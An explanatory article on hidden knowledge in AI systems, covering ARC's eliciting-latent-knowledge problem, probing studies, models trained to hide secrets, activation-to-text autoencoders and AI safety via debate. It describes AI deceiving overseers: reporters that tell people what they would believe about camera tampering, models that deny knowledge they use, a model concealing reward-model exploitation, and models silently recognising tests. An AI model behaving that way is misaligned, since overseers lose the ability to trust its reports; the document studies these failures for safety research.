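# Hidden knowledge in AI systems and the information gap with their overseers

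## What a trained model can know that its overseers cannot see

Hidden knowledge is information that an AI system represents internally and uses, or could use, but does not report. It is a problem for the system's overseer, meaning the person, team or weaker model that judges its outputs in training or in use. An overseer who lacks a relevant fact can read a bad answer carefully, find nothing wrong, and approve it.

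The information gap comes from how developers build AI systems. Most current systems are neural networks, which turn an input (a question, some video) into an output through a long chain of arithmetic. Millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine what that arithmetic does. Developers run examples through the network, measure how far each output is from the one they wanted (the loss), and adjust the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it, usually by gradient descent. This process finds weights that produce a low loss, but developers don't specify the steps by which the network should reach its answers.

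That intermediate computation consists of activations, the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. Anything the network has worked out about the input has to be somewhere in these activations. An overseer with full access can copy the weights and record every activation, but the numbers aren't labelled with what they represent. For most purposes, overseers still judge a system by its outputs and behaviour.

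Overseers do have partial tools for reading a model's activations. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, describes a "Jacobian lens". The researchers estimated how a small change in the activations at each layer shifts the words a model will produce now or later, averaged across a thousand prompts. They use this average to turn a single activation into a short list of words that the model is disposed to say. In safety tests the list sometimes contained *fake* or *fictional*, a sign that the model had recognised the test, and removing those representations could bring out hidden malicious behaviour. The researchers call the lens approximate and incomplete. It covers only concepts that fit in one vocabulary item, and it returns mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised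 Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that aims to produce explanations in plain language instead of word lists.

Economists call a situation in which one party to a relationship knows something relevant that the other does not an information asymmetry. They study it most closely where one party, the principal, delegates a task to another, the agent. Two different things can escape the principal. A shop owner who cannot tell whether the night guard sleeps through the shift faces hidden action. If the owner watches the guard all night on video but does not know, as the guard does, that the back lock is broken, the problem is hidden information. Better surveillance helps with the sleeping guard and does little about the lock. AI systems raise both problems, but hidden knowledge belongs with the lock. (Formal models of delegation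 usually take the agent's interests as given, which is a large assumption for something whose motives, if it has any, come out of training.)

### The SmartVault

The standard illustration comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which guards a diamond in a room watched by a camera. The building has too many sensors and moving parts for its owners to work out how to operate them against a skilled burglar, so they have an AI do it. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. A search procedure then goes through many sequences and picks one whose forecast looks good to people, or to a model trained to imitate their ratings.

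The search selects plans by their predicted footage. One plan might trap the burglar, while another might end with the diamond stolen and a fake on the pedestal, or with a camera that someone has tampered with. The predicted video shows a diamond on the pedestal in every case. A bad plan can win without any part of the system wanting to deceive anyone, as long as it looks as good as the plans that protect the diamond and is too complicated for people to follow.

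Yet to correctly predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond after someone has tampered with it, the predictor has to account for the tampering somewhere in its computation. In that sense it knows about the tampering, while the people watching the predicted footage do not. Those people can see the whole action sequence, so this is a case of hidden information, not hidden action. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training a model to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer.

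Christiano and colleagues favour using many independent sensors, such as cameras, but decline to rely on them. A sophisticated enough plan may defeat them all, and they think it is dangerous to depend on continually adding equipment to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

### Two reporters with the same score

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" starts from the idea of simply asking the model. Developers attach a new component, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on cases where people are sure of the answer, for instance recordings in which a weak AI ran the vault and any tampering was obvious. They hope it will keep answering truthfully when people are not sure.

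This is plausible, because the predictor already has an understanding of the scene, and putting it into words may be the natural way to answer. But a quite different reporter does just as well in training. To define the two reporters precisely, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the humans each reason with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables in which arrows show which depend on which. The predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. A person's might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "out of the country".

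A direct translator converts the predictor's own picture of the world into human terms. It goes through the points in that picture to find the diamond, then reports which of the person's categories that location falls under. A human simulator takes from the predictor only the earlier footage, the actions and the forecast footage, and answers with what a person would conclude from them. If the forecast shows a diamond and a human would suspect nothing, the simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

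A hypothetical example shows why training cannot distinguish the translator from the simulator. Suppose the predictor understands every scene and each reporter does its own job perfectly. If people label 1,000 clips correctly, both reporters match all 1,000 labels. If people mislabel 5 of those clips, the simulator reproduces the mistakes and still matches all 1,000 labels, while the translator gives the true answers and matches 995. On 10 new clips of tampering that no human could detect, scored against what really happened, the translator gets all 10 right and the simulator gets all 10 wrong.

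| Invented example | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 clips, all labels correct (matches with labels) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The same 1,000 clips, 5 labels wrong (matches with labels) | 995 | 1,000 |
| 10 clips of undetectable tampering (matches with the truth) | 10 | 0 |

Gradient descent minimises the loss, and with perfect labels the loss doesn't favour either reporter. Training then produces whichever one it reaches more easily, and Christiano and colleagues see no obvious way to tell which that will be. With imperfect labels the data favour the simulator, because the labels came from people looking at videos, and a model of those people predicts the labels better.

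Adding the 10 tampering clips to the training set would make things worse, because the same people would have to label them and would mark each one "safe". If the other 1,000 labels were all correct, the simulator would then match all 1,010 labels, while the translator would match only 1,000.

In their appendix on data errors, Christiano and colleagues worry less about labelling mistakes than about the tie in the first row of the table, which cleaner data cannot break. Developers have several promising ways to reduce or tolerate labelling mistakes, such as penalising a reporter only for answers that people confidently judge to be wrong, or training an AI critic to point out how a label might be mistaken. A procedure that favoured the honest reporter on perfect data would also still work with a small number of errors, though that number could be very small. Christiano and colleagues consider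 a case in which developers want a billion examples without a single mistake.

Christiano and colleagues agree that no real network reasons with a tidy Bayes net, but they judge training methods by the worst case. They argue that a predictor could work this way, at least in part, and that a training method that fails in so simple a setting gives little reason for confidence in a messier one. This standard is reasonable for a group looking for a method with guarantees, but a worst-case argument can't settle how often ordinary training would produce a simulator. In announcing the report, ARC described the core difficulty as learning to map an AI's model of the world onto a human's. The difference between the two sets of concepts, known as ontology mismatch, makes an honest translation hard to specify.

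### When a model gives a bad answer while knowing better

The reporter may give a wrong answer because the predictor is mistaken, so a wrong answer alone doesn't show that anything was hidden. Christiano and colleagues count a failure only if three conditions hold. First, the model has to understand the question. Being able to predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean would be enough. Second, its answer has to be unambiguously wrong, which usually means that the question is about something concrete and the case isn't borderline. Third, the model has to know that the answer is wrong. The best evidence of this is that it correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while denying that the event took place.

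The fake diamond case meets all three conditions. Answering "yes, the diamond is still there" is a plain failure if the predictor forecasts a sparkling object on the pedestal because the plan put a replica there, and can also predict human sentences containing "diamond" and "still in the room".

The conditions depend heavily on the word "know", which the appendix that states the problem in full describes through informal signs rather than a formal definition. The question should be about a real thing with observable effects that people roughly understand, and the model should be able to predict how people talk about it. Some feature of the model's internal processing should be reliably correlated with that thing, and the correlation should be part of the reason the model achieves a low loss. On the particular input, the model's output should also do better than it would have if its stated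 answer had been true. Christiano and colleagues do not claim that knowledge requires all of these signs, or that anyone knows how to test for them in an arbitrary case. They write that until someone solves the problem, "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment."

That would be a poor foundation for a measurement, but it is tolerable for the paper's purpose because the paper covers only what it calls narrow elicitation: straightforward questions with clear answers. In a borderline example, an AI's model of disease involves viruses, but the people questioning it believe that flu comes from miasma, or bad air. They ask whether miasma was present at a party. The paper would not count a wrong answer as a compelling failure, since the human concept is too loose to make any answer clearly wrong.

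### Measuring hidden knowledge

Experimenters need something they can compute. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. Take a question, a set of correct answers and a set of plausible incorrect ones, and a scoring function that uses the model to give each answer a number. The model's knowledge of the fact, K, is the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher number:

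K = (pairs with the correct answer scored higher) ÷ (all pairs)

When a question has several phrasings, K is the average over them. An external scoring function may use only the probabilities the model assigns to its output words, while an internal one may also use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal function gives a higher average K than every external function, by a margin large enough to rule out chance.

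One of their test questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its code with a BMW engine. The candidates included two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Ranking the answers by the probability that the model, Gemma 2 9B, would generate them put the correct answer first in three of the eight pairs. Ranking them by the probability the model gave to "correct" when asked to judge each answer did so in five pairs, and ranking them with a classifier that read the model's activations did so in all eight.

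The full study tested three open-weight language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers, added the true answer if it was missing, and had another language model grade every candidate against the known answer. Their internal function was a probe, a linear classifier that they trained on the model's activations for 2,000 separate questions. The probe beat the best of three external scores in all twelve combinations of model and question type, with an average relative gap of 40% (57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama). In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not generated it in 1,000 attempts.

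Researchers dispute how much of this knowledge should be called "hidden". In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a very small model 1,200 logic problems, half of them with valid conclusions, and it answered "yes" to every one. A probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the gap between the model's own output scores for "yes" and "no" scored 0.89 on the same measure. The model's threshold for answering "yes" was far too low, and correcting it raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a model of 8 billion weights, the probe's advantage over the output scores shrank to 0.008. A wrong threshold does not explain the 40% reported by Gekhman and colleagues, because K depends on rankings, which the threshold does not affect, and they had already compared the probe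 with output probabilities. A second finding is a bigger problem for their result. When Villuri and colleagues had models write out their own conclusions, ten surface features of the text, such as length and format, predicted correctness as well as the activations did, and they argue that earlier probing studies lacked this control.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, predicted whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or those of a different model reading the same question. The other model's activations mostly worked about as well. The model's own activations gave an advantage only on factual questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, and that advantage was about 5%. They gave no advantage on mathematics questions, even when only one model was right. Much of what probes detect is therefore the difficulty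 of the question, which is not private to the model.

Asking differently can also bring out some knowledge that looks hidden. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it when given the Wikipedia passage leading up to it. By that test, GPT-5 and Gemini-3 had encoded 95–98% of 2,150 facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they failed to recall 25–33% of the facts when asked in other ways. Across the models studied, reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but could not be recalled directly.

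These are failures of retrieval. Nobody had trained the models to match an overseer's false beliefs about buses or record labels, so the experiments show a gap between activations and answers but not the mechanism that ARC fears. They also depend on questions whose answers the experimenters already know. Gekhman and colleagues needed the answers to label examples for training the probe and to grade the candidates when they computed K. An overseer could train a probe on such questions and then apply it to one that nobody can answer, but would have no way to check the result. On questions about spouses and authors, a well-informed person would mark exactly the true answers as true, so a probe that had learned to track the person's verdict would score as well as one that tracked the truth, just as the human simulator did on the 1,000 correctly labelled clips.

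## Attempts to make a model report what it knows

Training on questions that people can answer correctly gives a direct translator no advantage over a human simulator. Developers could get better labels than an ordinary observer's, or keep the same labels and penalise some property that simulators have and translators lack. Christiano and colleagues analysed several versions of both ideas theoretically.

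### Builder and breaker

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" tests ideas through a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a possible world in which it might fail, including how the predictor reasons and how people arrive at their answers. The builder explains what a good reporter would do in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead. The builder can object that the breaker's case is inconsistent or that training would favour the good reporter. If the objection holds, the breaker has to find a new case; otherwise, the builder has to find a new strategy. The breaker won the first round with the human simulator, a reporter that predicts what a person would answer instead of reporting what the predictor knows.

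The breaker's case only has to be possible, not likely, which would be an odd standard in ordinary engineering. Networks may never turn into human simulators in practice. Christiano and colleagues report that some people who are optimistic about AI safety seem to believe they never will, and ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* concedes that such situations "may or may not come up in practice".

They reply mainly that a method that depends on people outsmarting AI systems could fail soon after the systems overtake them, and that experiments on weaker models might give little warning. If progress is fast, nobody would have time to develop a replacement. They also think the worst case may be easier to work on, since they can reject many strategies on paper in the time it would take to test one experimentally.

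A strategy that fails in theory may still be useful, and Christiano and colleagues expect that a best guess at a practical strategy would use many of the ideas they had shown could fail. ARC acknowledges on its website that its approach "may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic ML models".

### Better labels

Suppose a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels the footage. A person might be able to think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator considers three of them and exploits one. An observer who checks three others concludes that the footage is genuine. The operator's label records the tampering, so a reporter that imitates the observer gets this clip wrong, while the translator gets it right.

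The breaker responds with a better simulator, which still reasons in human concepts but is more thorough than any single observer and checks all 100 weaknesses. It misses the operator's tampering only when the predictor has also missed it, and the translator would be wrong in those cases too. The two reporters therefore score equally again. Their answers differ once the vault's AI finds an attack that nobody could have thought of, such as one that uses an unfamiliar fact about transistors to corrupt the computer's memory under conditions that look innocuous.

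AI assistants could teach people about the transistors, and the operator could then carry out and label more sophisticated attacks. Researchers have proposed several ways to train such assistants, including debate. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest and do their job well. Their counterexample is that teaching people may take much more compute than improving the forecasts directly, because gradient descent can improve them without anyone understanding how, whereas science has to produce ideas that people can follow. For example, a network that predicts how proteins fold might take far less compute to train than one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does.

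ARC wants a method that needs only slightly more computation than training the same system without it. Within that budget, people and their assistants may never learn everything the predictor has learned. A simulator of the best-informed people possible within the budget would then pass every test and still miss the remaining attacks. This counterexample is less secure than the previous one because it depends on a comparison of the computation required, which is supported in the report only by an intuition.

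A more speculative strategy, imitative generalization, uses gradient descent to search for the change to people's understanding of the world that would let them make the best predictions. People then use this improved understanding to label the footage. If the search works, they understand the world at least as well as the predictor does.

But the picture of the world that predicts best may not contain diamonds or robbers. People could end up with an excellent set of rules about atoms and no way to tell from it whether the diamond is in the room. This problem, called ontology mismatch, defeats the strategy because a search for good predictions need not preserve the concepts people use in their questions. Christiano and colleagues use atoms mainly as a convenient illustration. They also describe an AI that forecasts society through principles that never refer to any individual's beliefs. They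 worry most about a "messy" mismatch, in which much of the network's computation doesn't correspond to any concept people would recognise.

People could at least examine the new model. Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving, from aliens who simulate our universe, the code that runs the simulation. Matching the code to familiar objects might take years but could still be much quicker than discovering the rules from scratch, and the right match might be obvious once found. They want a procedure that would recognise the right match for any model, but they don't have one. A naive search for a match that gives plausible answers could find the human simulator again.

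### Penalising the simulator

The other approach leaves the labels alone and changes what training minimises:

total loss = loss on the answers + λ × penalty

Here λ is the weight on the penalty. If two reporters match every label, training selects the one with the smaller penalty. The builder therefore needs a penalty that is always smaller for the translator.

Penalising complexity can favour a translator over a simulator, because a simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, while a translator needs only a kind of dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones. But the simulator's size depends only on the people, while the dictionary can grow with the predictor. Once the dictionary is more complex than the model of human thought, the penalty favours the simulator. For example, the dictionary entry for how many people are in a room is short if the predictor represents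 the room in terms of solid bodies, and longer if it does so in terms of molecules, atoms or fields.

A penalty on computation time works better. To answer even one question, the simulator has to reason through a person's picture of the whole scene, while the translator can look up something the predictor has already worked out. That lookup may still be slow if the predictor has ten trillion variables. But the translator has a lasting advantage because it reuses the predictor's work, and the amount it can reuse may grow with the predictor.

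Whether that is enough depends on the training questions. If they require only easy human reasoning, the simulator needs only a small, fixed amount of computation. Harder questions help only where the translator can answer with less computation than any version of the simulator. A question about an encrypted message, for example, might not help because neither could answer it. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out a clever dataset that gives the translator a large enough advantage, and they found this counterexample much more hopeful than the earlier ones.

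Developers could also penalise a reporter for relying on variables that the predictor computes late. The penalty would count all the computation needed to produce the activations the reporter reads, plus the reporter's own. The simulator needs the forecast footage, which comes at the very end of the predictor's computation, while the translator can use earlier variables that represent the diamond itself. If a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and leaves with the diamond, and the screen later rips, the translator can answer as soon as the predictor has predicted the theft. The simulator can't answer until the predictor has also predicted whether the screen will rip, because that determines what people will believe.

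The breaker's response is a reporter that answers "safe" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond will stay in the room or that people will believe it stayed. A very careful robber might tamper with the camera first and go through with the theft only if nobody can detect it. At the moment of tampering, the diamond might still stay or be stolen, but people will believe it stayed either way, so the reporter answers "safe" immediately. If this shortcut ever saves computation on the training set, the penalty on computation favors it.

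Christiano and colleagues also considered comparing a reporter's answers across many inputs. If two scenes were almost identical except that the tampering was visible in only one, a reporter that mentioned tampering only there would look suspicious. A bad reporter could learn to keep its answers consistent, but they describe their argument that it could do so with little computation as "very far from watertight".

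### ARC after the report

In December 2021, Paul Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that they would make significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or a clear understanding of why the problem is hard. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution is possible at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

ARC opened the problem to outsiders in early 2022, offering prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for proposed strategies. According to ARC's *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, plus 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. Several entries contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered, which suggests that the report had covered the obvious ones.

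ARC then changed its approach. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, its follow-up to the report, uses the report's vault example to examine how to distinguish a forecast that shows a diamond because the diamond will be there from one that shows it because someone will tamper with the cameras. A detector that flags forecasts with unusual causes would not need to translate the predictor's whole model of the world into human terms.

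ARC's goals have since moved further from the original question. *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a shift to the more concrete goal of understanding a network's outputs better than one could by running it on random inputs. A later overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, treats checking whether outputs look good "for the right reasons" as optional. ARC's website still refers readers to the 2021 report for its broader agenda, but ARC has not announced a solution to ELK.

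Christiano described ARC's current plan in *Returning to ARC* (2026), after taking over again as executive director. ARC wants to find mechanistic explanations of why a network behaves as it does in training, and use them to predict how it will behave in other situations. Such an explanation might show, for example, that a model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. The plan requires that good explanations exist, and Christiano thinks they very likely do. It also requires that finding them is not much harder than training the network, which he considers less than 50% likely. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. ARC had different goals in 2021, so these odds can't be compared directly with the ones from that year.

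### Models with planted secrets

Experimenters can avoid the worst case by building a model that hides something they already know. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a fact but not disclose it. One gives hints about a secret word without stating it. Another answers personal questions as though it knows the user's gender, but denies knowing it when asked. The third follows an encoded instruction in its prompt but won't reveal it.

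The word and gender models are versions of Gemma 2 9B. The researchers trained the word model on only 300 conversations and the gender model on only 500 samples, and both on examples of the model refusing to reveal the secret. They mixed in ten times as many samples of unrelated chat, because training on a small, narrow dataset can leave traces in the activations that make a secret unrealistically easy to find. The model with the encoded instruction, built on Llama 3.3 70B, needed 43,000 samples. On tasks that require the secret, all three models did about as well as the original models did when told the secret.

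A smaller language model acted as auditor. The researchers told it what kind of secret to look for and allowed it one guess at the word or the gender and five at the instruction. They also gave it evidence from various techniques, some using only the audited model's text input and output and others reading its activations. Many of these techniques improved the auditor's guesses. A text-only technique that gets around the audited model's refusals worked best in all three settings. Reading activations helped consistently, but less.

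These models use information that they deny having, which is closer to what ARC fears than a model that fails to recall a fact. But the researchers trained the denial in directly, so a method only has to get around the model's learned refusal to say a word it already has. A human simulator has no such refusal. It has learned to answer from a person's beliefs, so a cleverly worded request might produce the same wrong answer. The secrets are also ordinary human concepts, so ontology mismatch never arises. As in the experiments with probes, the researchers could check the results only because they already knew the answers.

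### Turning activations into text

The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues come closer to removing the human from the training signal. An autoencoder is a system that compresses data and then tries to rebuild it, and here the compressed form is a passage of English. One copy of the language model, the verbalizer, takes an activation *h* and produces a text *z*. A second copy, the reconstructor, takes only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt version:

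loss = average of ‖*h* − reconstruction(*z*)‖²

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 means it is perfect. The researchers first trained both parts on summaries that another Claude model had written, after which the score was usually 0.3 to 0.4. The finished autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8.

They used the method to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test without mentioning it. They sampled 50 points in the model's responses in each transcript and flagged the transcript if the explanation at any point described the situation as a test. The method flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. Among 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using the model for coding, it flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations. When the researchers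 rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, the share of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same in all of them.

The percentages do not measure how strongly the model believes it is being tested. In one evaluation that gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the method flagged fewer transcripts than simply reading the model's own words did, apparently because 50 points were too few to catch the relevant passage.

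An intervention gives better evidence that the explanations capture something the model uses. A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while the system prompt contained code that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the explanation of one activation to describe a penalty for even numbers, ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. This made odd answers more common and had a larger effect than a random change.

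This training gives a human simulator no advantage because the loss doesn't depend on anyone's judgment about the diamond, but it doesn't depend on whether the text is true either. The verbalizer is scored on how well its text helps rebuild an activation, and false text can help. Its explanations often contain invented details, such as the name of a Korean king who does not appear in the passage. On average, deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to verify individual claims. The researchers could check these claims against the passage, but they acknowledge that this doesn't directly show whether claims about the model's thinking are accurate.

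In the vault example, the predictor's activations would represent both the tampering and the footage of a safe diamond. An explanation could leave out the tampering and still describe the footage well enough to reconstruct most of the activation. A score of 0.8 leaves a fifth of the variance unexplained, and the missing part may be important. If the predictor's concepts have no human equivalent, the explanation may describe only the nearest familiar theme.

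Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted motive. Other researchers had trained it to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. AI auditors with access to an autoencoder could identify the motive without seeing the training data, which auditors with earlier tools could not reliably do. But the results depended heavily on which layer the autoencoder read. Autoencoders that read a later layer produced text that mentioned some of the specific flaws but not reward models.

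The autoencoder in the reward-model audit started as a copy of the model under audit, which may be a weakness. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes a test of activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe or answer questions about activations. In a model with a hidden behaviour involving Italian food, a control oracle detected the behaviour with an accuracy of about 0.65, while an oracle built from that model scored 0.19. For a hidden behaviour involving submarines, the control scored about 0.7 and the model's own oracle about 0.03. The reward-model audit succeeded, so using a copy of the target does not always prevent detection, but a tool that starts with the target's weights may leave out the same things the target does.

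Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) changed the training instead of reading activations. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, they told a model during training how easily its evaluator could be swayed, then described a stricter evaluator than any it had trained with. On one-digit sums, the model endorsed a user's wrong answer 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions, though three of the nine training runs failed to learn the behaviour. The researchers knew the correct sums, but on a question that nobody can check, a human simulator could respond to the description of a stricter evaluator by imitating a more careful person, who might still believe the diamond was safe.

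## Debate between two models before a less-informed judge

An overseer who cannot tell whether a model's answer is true could reward a second, equally capable model for finding mistakes in it. The overseer would then only have to settle the point the two models disagree on, which may be much easier than answering the original question. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models this way.

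### The rules and the central claim

Debate is a zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. Two debaters, usually called Alice and Bob, each answer the same question, and their answers may match. They then take turns making a limited number of short statements. A judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information, and training pushes each debater to win as often as possible. Both debaters can be copies of one model, which keeps them evenly matched. After training, developers can use the opening answers without running any debates.

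Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would choose Bob. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each statement answers the one before it, so a short debate follows a single path through an enormous tree of possible arguments, without either debater listing the merits of every destination. If Alice switched to Hawaii halfway through, Bob should win, because Bali was already a good enough answer to Alaska.

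The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is true, a debater who gives a false answer will probably lose to an equally capable opponent, so two debaters playing as well as possible should both tell the truth. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical question whose answer could differ between settings.

In the SmartVault, Alice might present a plan and say that the diamond will stay safe. Bob knows whatever Alice knows about the plan and could win by naming the step that tampers with the camera. A human simulator in Alice's place would lose that debate, though people scoring its answers unaided would not penalize it. But this works only if Bob can make the judge see the tampering.

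### What a limited judge could check in principle

Irving and colleagues support their claim with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. They replace the human judge with a program, H, that reads the question *q* and the debaters' statements and returns true or false. H must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. The debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly.

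| Help for the judge | The answer is "yes" if | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(*q*) | P |
| One adviser | ∃*x*. H(*q*, *x*) | NP |
| Two debaters, one statement each | ∃*x* ∀*y*. H(*q*, *x*, *y*) | Σ₂P |
| Two debaters, polynomially many statements | ∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … H(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) | PSPACE |

A single adviser can help by supplying evidence the judge can check. For example, someone who can't find the factors of a large number can still check two proposed factors by multiplying them. Adding an opponent makes the test stricter, because the adviser now needs a statement that holds up against every reply the opponent could make. With enough rounds, the judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on turns.

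Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle a large question. There are 6 primes up to 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose Alice claims there are 7. She has to split the range in half and give a count for each half. The two counts must add up to her total, so if the total is wrong, at least one of the counts is wrong too. Bob challenges a wrong count, and Alice has to split that half in turn.

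| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Alice's split | True counts | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 + 3 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 + 2 | 1 and 1 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 1 and 0 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 1 + 0 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge sees that it is 3 × 5, so Bob wins. The judge only had to do some addition and check one number. Since every round halves the range, a dispute about the first billion numbers would take about 30 rounds.

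Irving and colleagues don't expect machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) separately notes that even if a judge could certify a model's answers, it may remain unclear how to train a model to find them.

### Knowing more instead of thinking better

In 2018 few AI systems were better than people at the tasks that interested Irving and colleagues. To imitate a gap in ability, they gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits from 4 or 6 pixels, chosen at random from those with some ink. Both debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing a pixel to the judge. The debaters were search programs that tried thousands of continuations before each move.

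| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy, random pixels | Debate, liar can change the lie | Debate, liar commits to one lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Most of the difference came from whether the liar had to commit to one wrong digit. If the image is a 4 and the liar has to defend "7" throughout, the honest debater can choose pixels that rule out a 7. A liar who hasn't committed wins if the judge settles on any wrong digit, so the honest debater has to rule out nine digits with two or three pixels. Even with commitment, the honest debater got credit for an image only if it beat all nine possible lies, each in a separate game.

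Successful lies were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect that this happened because debaters could point only to pixels with ink. If blank pixels had been allowed, an honest debater could have disproved an 8 by pointing to a blank spot where an 8 would have a line.

The debaters could choose which pixels to reveal but could not change them. Debate fails without evidence that the judge can see and the debaters cannot change, just as two people cannot usefully argue about a coin toss before a judge who never sees the coin. In the SmartVault, the judge could confirm that a pixel belongs to the predicted footage, but pixels showing a fake diamond would pass the same check. Bob would need other evidence, such as a step in the plan whose effect on the camera the judge can verify.

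### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Bob wins the prime game by knowing the true count in each half. The PSPACE result relies on debaters with unlimited computing power, who would always know such things, but real debaters don't. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) had people debate physics questions and found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate.

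Barnes and Christiano illustrate this "obfuscated argument" problem with RSA-2048, the product of two very large primes. A fast test proves that the number is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater can deny this by picking some number X and claiming that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but would have to factor the number to say which. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would be a problem in practice, because the honest proof is visibly much simpler. They found the physics arguments much harder to tell apart.

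Such arguments are easy to build. The dishonest debater picks a related claim that would probably be true if the false answer were right and that otherwise has about an even chance of being true. After doing this many times, the debater is either defending something true or has accumulated enough false assumptions to support the false answer.

The judge can't simply reject long arguments, because honest ones may be just as long, and a dishonest opponent can always claim they contain a mistake somewhere. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is false, a judge who checks 20 steps at random will find it 2% of the time. The other 98% of the time, the argument looks exactly like a sound one. Barnes and Christiano conclude that judges can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for errors, or robust enough to fail only when many steps are wrong. For debaters limited to polynomial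 time, this restriction reduces the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who can also make random checks.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, reply with a game in which Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. They first published the paper in June 2025, and the July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches something a person can judge directly. Alice's reward is proportional to the size of Bob's error and is positive only if Alice is right about its direction.

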